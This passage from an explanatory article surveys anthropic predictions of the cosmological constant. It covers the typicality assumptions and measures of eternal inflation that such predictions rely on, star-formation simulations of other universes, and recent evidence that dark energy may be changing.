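where ρ_m is the matter density and σ is the strength of the density variations on the scale of galaxies. Since σ is proportional to Q, *y* is proportional to Λ/Q³. The collapsed fraction again depends only on this ratio and is proportional to erfc(0.8*y*^(1/3)), where erfc is a standard function that falls from 1 towards 0. With a flat prior for ρ_V, the joint probability is

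*P*(σ) erfc(0.8*y*^(1/3)) dρ_V dσ.

For a given σ, a small step in ρ_V equals ρ_mσ³ times a step in *y*. Because ρ_mσ³ is ρ_m times σ³, and ρ_m at a fixed early time is the same constant throughout, the probability becomes

[σ³*P*(σ) dσ] × [erfc(0.8*y*^(1/3)) d*y*].

The first bracket contains only σ and the second only *y*, so the distribution of *y* is the same whether or not Q varies. Garriga and Vilenkin calculated that 95 percent of observers find a *y* between 0.043 and 16, and our value lies within this range. A penalty for disturbed planets that depends on Q alone would affect only the first bracket, so it would not alter the result.

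This rescues the prediction but narrows it, since it no longer covers ρ_V and Q separately. The first bracket is also a problem. In simple models of inflation, Q² is proportional to a constant λ that sets the strength of a field's interaction with itself. If λ has a flat prior, a Q of 10⁻⁴ is about 100,000 times more probable than our 10⁻⁵. Garriga and Vilenkin rejected that prior because a smaller λ makes space inflate more, which creates more room for observers. But including this extra volume makes values near 10⁻⁶ many orders of magnitude more probable than ours. They concluded that the density variations probably came from a different field that does not affect how much space inflates.

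That is a reasonable conclusion, but it shows how easily such a theory can be kept after a wrong prediction. When the calculation gave the wrong Q, they revised the model of inflation and kept the assumption that we are typical observers.

### Smolin's two objections

Lee Smolin asked in 2004 what a failed anthropic prediction would refute. He raised different objections to Weinberg's bound and to the later probabilities.

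Smolin compared the bound with a prediction by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who noted that life needs carbon, that the Big Bang could not have made it, and that stars could make it only if the carbon nucleus had a certain excited state. Experimenters then found that state. Smolin pointed out that the remark about life is unnecessary, because the argument can start from the fact that the universe visibly contains a lot of carbon. Weinberg's bound likewise follows from the existence of galaxies, and a robot could derive it. If astronomers had measured a ρ_V above the bound, they would have looked for an error in the theory of galaxy formation or considered a larger Q, and they would have learned nothing about other universes.

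Smolin is right that anyone can infer the bound in this way, so the bound is not evidence for other universes. But inferring that ρ_V is small does not explain why it is small. Observer selection can explain that if ρ_V varies between subuniverses.

The probabilities also depend on the assumption that we are typical observers, which Smolin saw no independent reason to believe. He argued that each of us is typical in some groups and untypical in others, and that most people do not live in the largest city or the most populous country. He also discussed the *doomsday argument*, in which someone assumes they are typical of all humans who will ever live and infers that about as many people will live after them as before. Anyone who had reasoned this way a thousand years ago would have been wrong.

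This test is biased against the assumption, because we can check the inference only for people who have already had a great many successors, and those are the people for whom it fails. If everyone who ever lives assumes that they are not among the first 5 percent of humans, 95 percent of them are right.

Smolin's other evidence was that the probability drops from 10 percent to 1 in 10,000 when Q varies. But letting Q vary changes the physical theory, and different theories ought to give different predictions. The drop shows that we need to know what varies, and not knowing is a serious gap, but it does not show that typicality is unreliable.

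Doing without the assumption is also hard. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (Barlow 2025) discusses an attempt by James Hartle and Mark Srednicki. They imagined a universe with 1,000 successive cycles, each either red or blue. In one theory all the cycles are red, and in a second, equally plausible at the start, only one is. We see red. Hartle and Srednicki asked how likely it is, under each theory, that at least one observer sees red. If nearly every cycle contains observers, that probability is close to one under both theories, so the second theory keeps a probability of about one half.

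Barlow argues that they replaced what we know, that *we* see red, with the weaker fact that *someone* does. His own calculation gives the second theory a probability of 1 in 1,001. The same issue arises for the vacuum energy because, with enough subuniverses, someone observes every value that permits observers. A measurement can therefore count against the theory only if we also assume something about which observers we are likely to be.

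### Counting observations instead of galaxies

To treat ourselves as a random draw, we have to specify the *reference class* we are drawn from. Hartle (2004), in *Anthropic Reasoning and Quantum Cosmology*, lists possible conditions from the most to the least specific: human beings, carbon-based life, anything that gathers and uses information, at least one galaxy, a universe older than 5 billion years, and no condition at all. He recommends the weakest condition that gives a useful answer, because nobody can calculate how often humans evolve. Calculations about ρ_V use galaxies and age, on the assumption that a stricter condition would barely change the result.

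In 2006 Starkman and Trotta, in *Why anthropic reasoning cannot predict Λ*, showed that a different choice can change it drastically. They weighted each universe by the largest number of observations that an observer in it could ever make. Their calculation has four steps:

1. **Energy within reach.** A positive ρ_V eventually carries distant matter away faster than anyone can reach it, so an observer can collect only a limited amount of energy. The smaller ρ_V is, the more matter stays within reach.
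2. **Cost of an observation.** Every observation uses some energy, and the minimum is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. In a universe with a positive ρ_V this temperature never falls below a floor proportional to √ρ_V.
3. **Number of observations.** An observer who saves all the energy until the universe has cooled to the floor can make the most observations. Dividing the energy by the minimum cost gives a number proportional to 1/ρ_V when ρ_V is well below our value, and it falls even faster when ρ_V is well above it.
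4. **Probability.** With a flat prior, this number is also the relative probability of observing each ρ_V.

A probability proportional to 1/ρ_V gives equal weight to every tenfold range. There are infinitely many such ranges between our value and zero, so the calculation needs a smallest possible ρ_V. Starkman and Trotta took this minimum from the estimate that string theory allows about 10⁵⁰⁰ different vacuums, which puts it about 377 orders of magnitude below our value. The probability of observing a ρ_V at least as large as ours is then 9 in a million. It rises to 5 in 10,000 if intelligent observers appear at a tenth of our universe's present age. The result does not depend strongly on string theory, since the same formulas give about 6 in 10,000 with a minimum only ten orders of magnitude below our value.

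They did not claim that their weighting is correct, only that it is no worse than counting galaxies. Because the two methods give such different predictions, they concluded that anthropic reasoning is ill-defined and cannot explain ρ_V.

Trotta and Starkman's weighting has a defect, however. Their companion paper, *What's the trouble with anthropic reasoning?*, states that observers make no observations until the universe has cooled to its minimum temperature. For our ρ_V that takes about a trillion years, so their count leaves out the measurement we have made. Even if civilisations made a few early observations and saved most of their energy for later, our early date would be extraordinarily untypical. We can reject this reference class without knowing anything about ρ_V, but we cannot reject counting galaxies in the same way.

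Trotta and Starkman also considered why anyone would measure the vacuum energy more than once. They argued that consulting a record or telling one's descendants counts as an observation, and that a civilisation has good reason to keep checking whether the value has changed. But they accepted that measuring it only once would be just as reasonable. If each civilisation counts once, the weighting is again a count of civilisations, and the preference for a tiny ρ_V disappears.

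Although this weighting fails, the method still gives a definite answer once the prior and the reference class are fixed. Some changes of class matter little, as Pogosian found when he compared Efstathiou's class with Vilenkin's. But no principle selects the class. Trotta and Starkman ask whether future generations count separately, or whether a whole civilisation is a single observer, and physics does not settle such questions. Comparing the predicted ρ_V with the measured value therefore tests the choice of class together with the theory of subuniverses.

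### Self-sampling and self-indication

People who agree on the reference class can still disagree about how to reason from their own existence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named two rules for doing so. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of the reference class in whichever world is real, without favouring worlds that contain more observers. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you weight each possible world by its number of observers.

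The standard illustration is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of the day, and wake her again on Tuesday. The question is how probable heads is when she wakes. Self-sampling gives one half, because the coin is fair and she was certain to wake either way. Self-indication gives one third, because tails produces twice as many awakenings.

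The same difference can affect predictions of ρ_V. Suppose that a universe with a small ρ_V contains nine observers and a universe with a large ρ_V contains one. If a coin toss decides which of the two exists, self-sampling gives you an even chance of finding the small value, while self-indication gives 90 percent. If both universes exist, nine of the ten observers find the small value, and both rules give 90 percent.

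Barlow proves a general version of this. His model has many possible values of the cosmological constant, each with the same small chance of occurring in some universe. The average number of observers in a universe depends on its value of the constant. Under self-indication, the probability of observing a value is proportional to that average number, however many universes there are, which gives the usual anthropic shift towards values that favour observers. Under self-sampling, the result depends on the number of universes. If there is rarely more than one, and every universe contains at least one observer, the flat prior stays flat. As the expected number of universes grows, the self-sampling result approaches the self-indication result.

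If only one universe exists and its ρ_V is drawn at random from a flat distribution, self-sampling makes every positive value up to Weinberg's anthropic bound of 550 times the matter density equally likely. Values above the bound are excluded because they would leave no observers. The chance that ρ_V is at most 2.3 times the matter density is then about 0.4 percent, compared with 5 to 12 percent if there are many subuniverses.

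Weinberg's argument assumes many subuniverses, so it works under either rule and does not depend on self-indication. Many philosophers find one consequence of self-indication absurd. Because it favours theories with more observers, in the limit it makes us certain that the universe is infinite before we have observed anything. Barlow's proof covers only finite numbers of observers, and in an infinite universe neither rule gives a probability without a measure.

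## Recalculations from 2007 to 2026: infinite universes, simulated galaxies and changing dark energy

A *measure* is a rule for comparing numbers of observers when those numbers are infinite. Weinberg's argument needs one because *eternal inflation*, the leading account of how subuniverses arise, produces infinitely many of them. In this theory, inflation stops in some places, which become pockets of ordinary space with their own vacuum energy. The space between the pockets keeps inflating and forms new pockets forever, and each pocket is itself infinitely large. Infinitely many observers therefore find each value of ρ_V that permits life, so the share who find a small value is infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined.

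### Why the answer depends on the cutoff

Whole numbers show the difficulty. In the usual order, half of them are even. If we list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, every number still appears once, but only a third of any long stretch is even. Physicists likewise count observers in a finite part of the universe and find the ratio the counts approach as that part grows without limit, but this ratio depends on how the part grows.

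De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure*, explain why predictions in eternal inflation depend so strongly on where the counted region ends. Space expands so fast that, at any time, most of its volume is in pockets that have only just formed, so most pockets lie close to the edge of that region. The obvious choice, counting everything up to a fixed time on clocks that move with the expansion, fails because observers who evolve a billion years faster than we did would have about exp(10⁶⁰) times more space to live in. Almost everyone would then live earlier than we do and see a warmer microwave background than we do.

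Martel and colleagues had in effect compared equal amounts of matter in each subuniverse and followed that matter forever. Bousso and colleagues object that if a subuniverse contains infinitely many protons and infinitely many observers, it is unclear why the number of observers per proton should matter. They also object that counting observers per proton may be meaningless where the particles differ from ours. This second objection is weak when only ρ_V varies, because all the subuniverses then start with the same matter.

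### Entropy within reach of one observer

In 2007 Bousso and colleagues used a different rule, the *causal entropic principle*. It counts only observations within one *causal diamond*, the region that a light signal could reach from the start of an observer's path through spacetime and return from by the path's end. It assumes that the number of observations there is proportional to the entropy that matter produces, since every observation uses energy and increases entropy.

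The diamond comes from a puzzle about black holes. If an evaporating black hole preserves information, the same quantum state seems to exist both inside the hole and in the radiation outside. Quantum mechanics forbids such copying. No observer can see both copies, so the contradiction disappears if physics describes only what a single observer can reach. Bousso applied the same restriction to cosmology.

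A larger ρ_V leaves less matter within reach, as in Starkman and Trotta's count of observations. The amount of matter in the diamond, added up over time, is proportional to 1/ρ_V. If matter produced entropy at a constant rate, a flat prior would give every tenfold range of ρ_V the same probability, and the calculation would again need a lower limit on ρ_V.

Bousso and colleagues found that most of the entropy comes from dust, which absorbs starlight and turns each visible photon into more than a hundred infrared ones. Entropy production peaked 2 to 3.5 billion years after the Big Bang and has declined since. A much larger causal diamond therefore captures little extra entropy, and a much smaller one is nearly empty before the peak. The most probable ρ_V is the one for which the amount of matter in the diamond is greatest at about the time of peak production. In our universe the diamond contains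 the most matter at 3.9 billion years. Since this time varies as 1/√ρ_V, the preferred value is 1.2 to 3.8 times ours.

The full calculation gives a median of 1.7 or 4.5 times the observed value, depending on which reconstruction of past star formation it uses. The observed value is within the central 68 percent of the distribution in both cases. Weinberg's mechanism contributes almost nothing to this agreement, because the diamond suppresses values of ρ_V well below those that would prevent galaxies from forming.

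Bousso had proposed the principle in 2006 for reasons unrelated to the size of ρ_V, although he knew the value it would have to match. Applying the principle also requires judging which entropy to count. Bousso and colleagues left out the entropy of the cosmological horizon, which would have added a huge amount, because they saw no connection between it and observers.

### Stopping the count after a fixed expansion

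De Simone and colleagues instead stop the count when space has expanded by a fixed factor. If a thin dust were spread evenly through an early patch of space and drifted with the expansion, the count would include only observers who live before the dust around them thins to a chosen density. They then take the limit as that density approaches zero. This *scale-factor cutoff* only mildly favors early observers. Those who see the microwave background at its present temperature have about 0.8 times as much space as those who saw it a billion years ago.

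The cutoff also avoids the problem Garriga and Vilenkin had with the fluctuation amplitude Q, where the extra volume from longer inflation overwhelmingly favoured the wrong values. If a region's length inflates by an additional factor of exp(*N*), its volume grows by an additional factor of exp(3*N*). But the region also reaches the cutoff sooner, so it must have started earlier, when there were fewer such regions by almost exactly the same factor, which nearly cancels the effect of the extra volume.

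Large values of ρ_V are unlikely because a universe dominated by vacuum energy expands exponentially and soon reaches the cutoff, which leaves little time for observers to evolve. De Simone and colleagues took the number of observers to be proportional to the matter in objects of at least 10¹² solar masses, and allowed 5 billion years for life to develop. Under these assumptions, values more than about ten times the observed one are very improbable. The prediction still agrees well with observation if the minimum mass is a hundred times smaller or the delay is anywhere from 3 to 7 billion years.

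They also included negative values of ρ_V. If observers can live almost until the final collapse, most of them find a negative ρ_V, and our value is just within two standard deviations of the mean. But life may end when the expansion stops, because galaxies then pull in matter ever faster and passing stars may disrupt planetary systems more often. In that case, our value is within one standard deviation of the mean.

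Physicists had studied this way of measuring time since the 1990s, so De Simone and colleagues did not invent it to explain ρ_V. But they acknowledged that theory gives little guidance and that one should judge measures by comparing their predictions with data. That is a reasonable way to eliminate measures, but an observed ρ_V used to select a measure cannot also test it independently.

Barnes, Elahi and colleagues (2018), in *Galaxy Formation Efficiency and the Multiverse Explanation of the Cosmological Constant*, reject this approach altogether. They argue that the measure has to follow from the theory of the multiverse and that a good fit is no reason to prefer it, because a contrived measure can make any ρ_V practically certain. Their objection is strongest when physicists use the same number to choose a measure and to confirm it. A measure selected because it gives the right age of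 the universe or the right Q could still make a prediction about ρ_V that observations could contradict.

### From collapsed matter to stars

Other researchers still compared equal amounts of matter, but replaced the collapsed fraction with a quantity more closely tied to life. Matter can collapse without forming stars, and the older results depended heavily on the minimum mass an object needed to be counted. Sudoh, Totani and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this dependence in *Testing anthropic reasoning for the cosmological constant* by counting all matter in *haloes*, the bound clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form. The chance of a ρ_V as small as ours was 3.4 percent with a minimum halo mass of 5 × 10¹¹ solar masses, but 0.58 percent with a minimum one-thousandth as large.

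They then removed the minimum and calculated how many stars would form. Their program generates random histories of merging haloes and applies formulas for cooling gas, star formation and supernovae, with settings that reproduce the galaxies we see. Supernovae blow gas out of small haloes, so a universe with a large ρ_V, which contains only small haloes, forms few stars. If the number of observers is proportional to the total mass of stars at 15 billion years, the probability is 6.7 percent. It rises to 9.7 percent if the number of observers is also proportional to the share of heavy elements.

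Barnes and colleagues used EAGLE, a much more detailed simulation that follows gas, stars and black holes through a large volume of space. They ran it with values of ρ_V from zero to 300 times ours and assumed that observers appear some time after stars form. The probability of observing a value as small as ours was 1.9 percent, or 2.5 percent if heavy elements make planets more common.

They repeated the calculation with the causal diamond and with the causal patch, a similar region that has no lower boundary. The probability of a value no larger than ours rose to between 73 and 93 percent. To find out why, they recalculated it with stars forming in every universe as they would without vacuum energy. With the diamond, the median moved only from 0.65 to 0.68 times our value. The preference for a small ρ_V therefore comes almost entirely from the shrinking region and very little from the failure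 of stars to form.

Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, modelled star formation with equations instead of a simulation, so they could follow it into the infinite future and consider cosmological constants up to 100,000 times ours. They assumed that the number of observers is proportional to the share of ordinary matter that ever becomes stars. The median value was 539 times the observed one, and the chance of a value as small as ours was 0.5 percent.

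The table compares these results with those from simulations that Oh and colleagues published in 2022, which Sorini and colleagues discuss. All four use a flat prior, exclude negative values and compare equal amounts of matter.

| Calculation | Method | Stand-in for observers | Median, as a multiple of our ρ_V | Chance of a value as small as ours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoh and colleagues | Formulas applied to random halo histories | Mass of stars at 15 billion years | 11 | 6.7% |
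| Barnes and colleagues | EAGLE simulations, up to 300 times our ρ_V | Stars formed, with a delay | 59 | 1.9% |
| Oh and colleagues | Simulations up to 100 times our ρ_V | All stars formed | 8 | 12.9% |
| Sorini and colleagues | Equations, up to 100,000 times our ρ_V | All stars ever formed | 539 | 0.5% |

### Why a large vacuum energy still allows stars

Star formation in our universe peaked about 3.5 billion years after the Big Bang, but the expansion did not begin to accelerate until 7.6 billion years. Barnes and colleagues found that haloes were by then gaining matter at about a tenth of their earlier maximum rate. The decline in star formation has other causes, and a universe without vacuum energy shows a similar decline. If ρ_V were ten times larger, the acceleration would begin at about 2.4 billion years, but much of the gas that goes on to form stars would already be inside haloes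 by then.

A still larger ρ_V does reduce the number of stars. At 100 times our value, the simulated universe turns about 0.5 percent of its ordinary matter into stars within 20 billion years, compared with 4 percent without vacuum energy. But a flat prior makes values between 10 and 100 times ours ninety times as likely as values between zero and ours, and an eightfold loss of stars is far too small to offset that.

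Sorini and colleagues identified another effect inside the haloes. When ρ_V is large, haloes stop growing early, so they are smaller but remain dense, and their gas cools quickly and keeps forming stars efficiently. When ρ_V is very small, haloes keep merging and become more diffuse, so their gas cools slowly. The share of matter that ends up in stars is therefore highest, at 27 percent, when ρ_V is about a tenth of our value. It is 23 percent at our value and does not drop below 5 percent until ρ_V exceeds 100 times our value.

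Their result also weakens Garriga and Vilenkin's explanation of why we live when the vacuum energy and matter densities are similar. About 32 percent of the stars that will ever exist in our universe have already formed, so we live at an ordinary time in its history. But if ρ_V were 100 times larger, half the stars would form after about 20 billion years, when the vacuum energy density would be about 10¹⁴ times the matter density. Typical observers in such a universe would therefore not find the two densities similar.

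### Why the calculations disagree

Sorini and colleagues point out that Sudoh and colleagues stopped counting at 15 billion years and so missed the stars that form late in universes with a large ρ_V. This cannot be the main reason the two groups' probabilities differ. When Sorini and colleagues ended their own count at 20.7 billion years, the probability rose only to 0.7 percent, whereas Sudoh and colleagues obtained 6.2 percent at 20 billion years. The two models must differ mostly in how efficiently haloes turn gas into stars.

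The range of ρ_V matters more for the comparison with Barnes and colleagues. In Sorini and colleagues' calculation, more than half of the probability lies above 300 times our value, a range the EAGLE simulations did not cover. Leaving out that range would at least double the 0.5 percent. Conversely, when Barnes and colleagues extended their curve to larger values, their median rose from about 60 to about 200 times ours.

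The effect of black holes is also uncertain. Energy from matter falling into them can heat gas and stop star formation in large galaxies. Sorini and colleagues did not model this separately, and they acknowledge that doing so might prevent many stars from forming late in universes with a large ρ_V, which would raise the probability. Comparing the simulations does not show whether it would, since Oh and colleagues also left black holes out and found the highest probability of the four.

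By the standard Martel and colleagues set in 1997, the anthropic argument fails if the observed ρ_V is more than a hundred times below the average. It fails on the figures of Sorini and colleagues, whose median is already 539 times the observed value, but survives on those of Sudoh and colleagues. The case against the simplest version of Weinberg's prediction therefore depends on star formation in universes that nobody can observe.

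Sorini and colleagues conclude that either there is no multiverse, or other quantities vary along with ρ_V, or one of their assumptions is wrong. One assumption is that ρ_V has a flat prior. If the energy whose fourth power gives ρ_V had a flat prior instead, the probability would be 39 percent. They give no weight to this agreement, because they know of no theoretical reason for such a prior and because the prior excludes negative values of ρ_V.

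### Dark energy that may be changing

All these calculations assume that *dark energy*, the energy behind the universe's accelerating expansion, is constant. Since 2024, some measurements have suggested that it is weakening.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona maps millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe made galaxies slightly more likely to be a particular distance apart, and the apparent size of that distance at different redshifts shows how fast space was expanding. In March 2025 the DESI team reported that its data and the microwave background together favoured changing dark energy over a constant at 3.1 standard deviations. With supernovae included, the figure was between 2.8 and 4.2, depending on which of three supernova catalogues the team used. Physicists usually require five standard deviations to claim a discovery.

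The supernova catalogue behind the highest figure came from the Dark Energy Survey. George Efstathiou, who had made the 1995 galaxy count, argued that it contained a mismatch of about 4 percent between the brightnesses of nearby and distant supernovae, and that correcting this removed most of the evidence for changing dark energy. The survey's scientists replied that improvements in their analysis explained most of the mismatch. Their recalibration, released in November 2025, nevertheless lowered the figure from 4.2 to 3.2. In January 2026 the survey published results from six years of galaxy observations, which fitted a changing dark energy no better than a constant one.

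If dark energy does change, at least part of what astronomers measured in 1998 is not vacuum energy in Weinberg's sense. In *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025), Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye combine a cosmological constant with an extremely light *axion*, a hypothetical particle. The axion field's positive energy drives the present acceleration but slowly declines. In their best fit to the DESI and Dark Energy Survey data, the constant is negative, so the expansion eventually reverses and the universe ends about 33 billion years after the Big Bang. The data leave the constant's value quite uncertain, and the fit predates the recalibration of the supernovae.

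A negative constant would be consistent with observer selection. On its own, a constant of the measured size but opposite sign would let a universe last about 35 billion years, long enough for life. But the probabilities in the table would no longer apply, because they compare a positive constant with a measurement that would really be the sum of a constant and the axion field's energy. Selection would depend on that sum while galaxies form and on the time left before the collapse. A new calculation would need to include negative constants, which most earlier calculations left out, and a prior for the axion's mass, energy and starting point, because Weinberg's argument for a flat prior covers only the constant.
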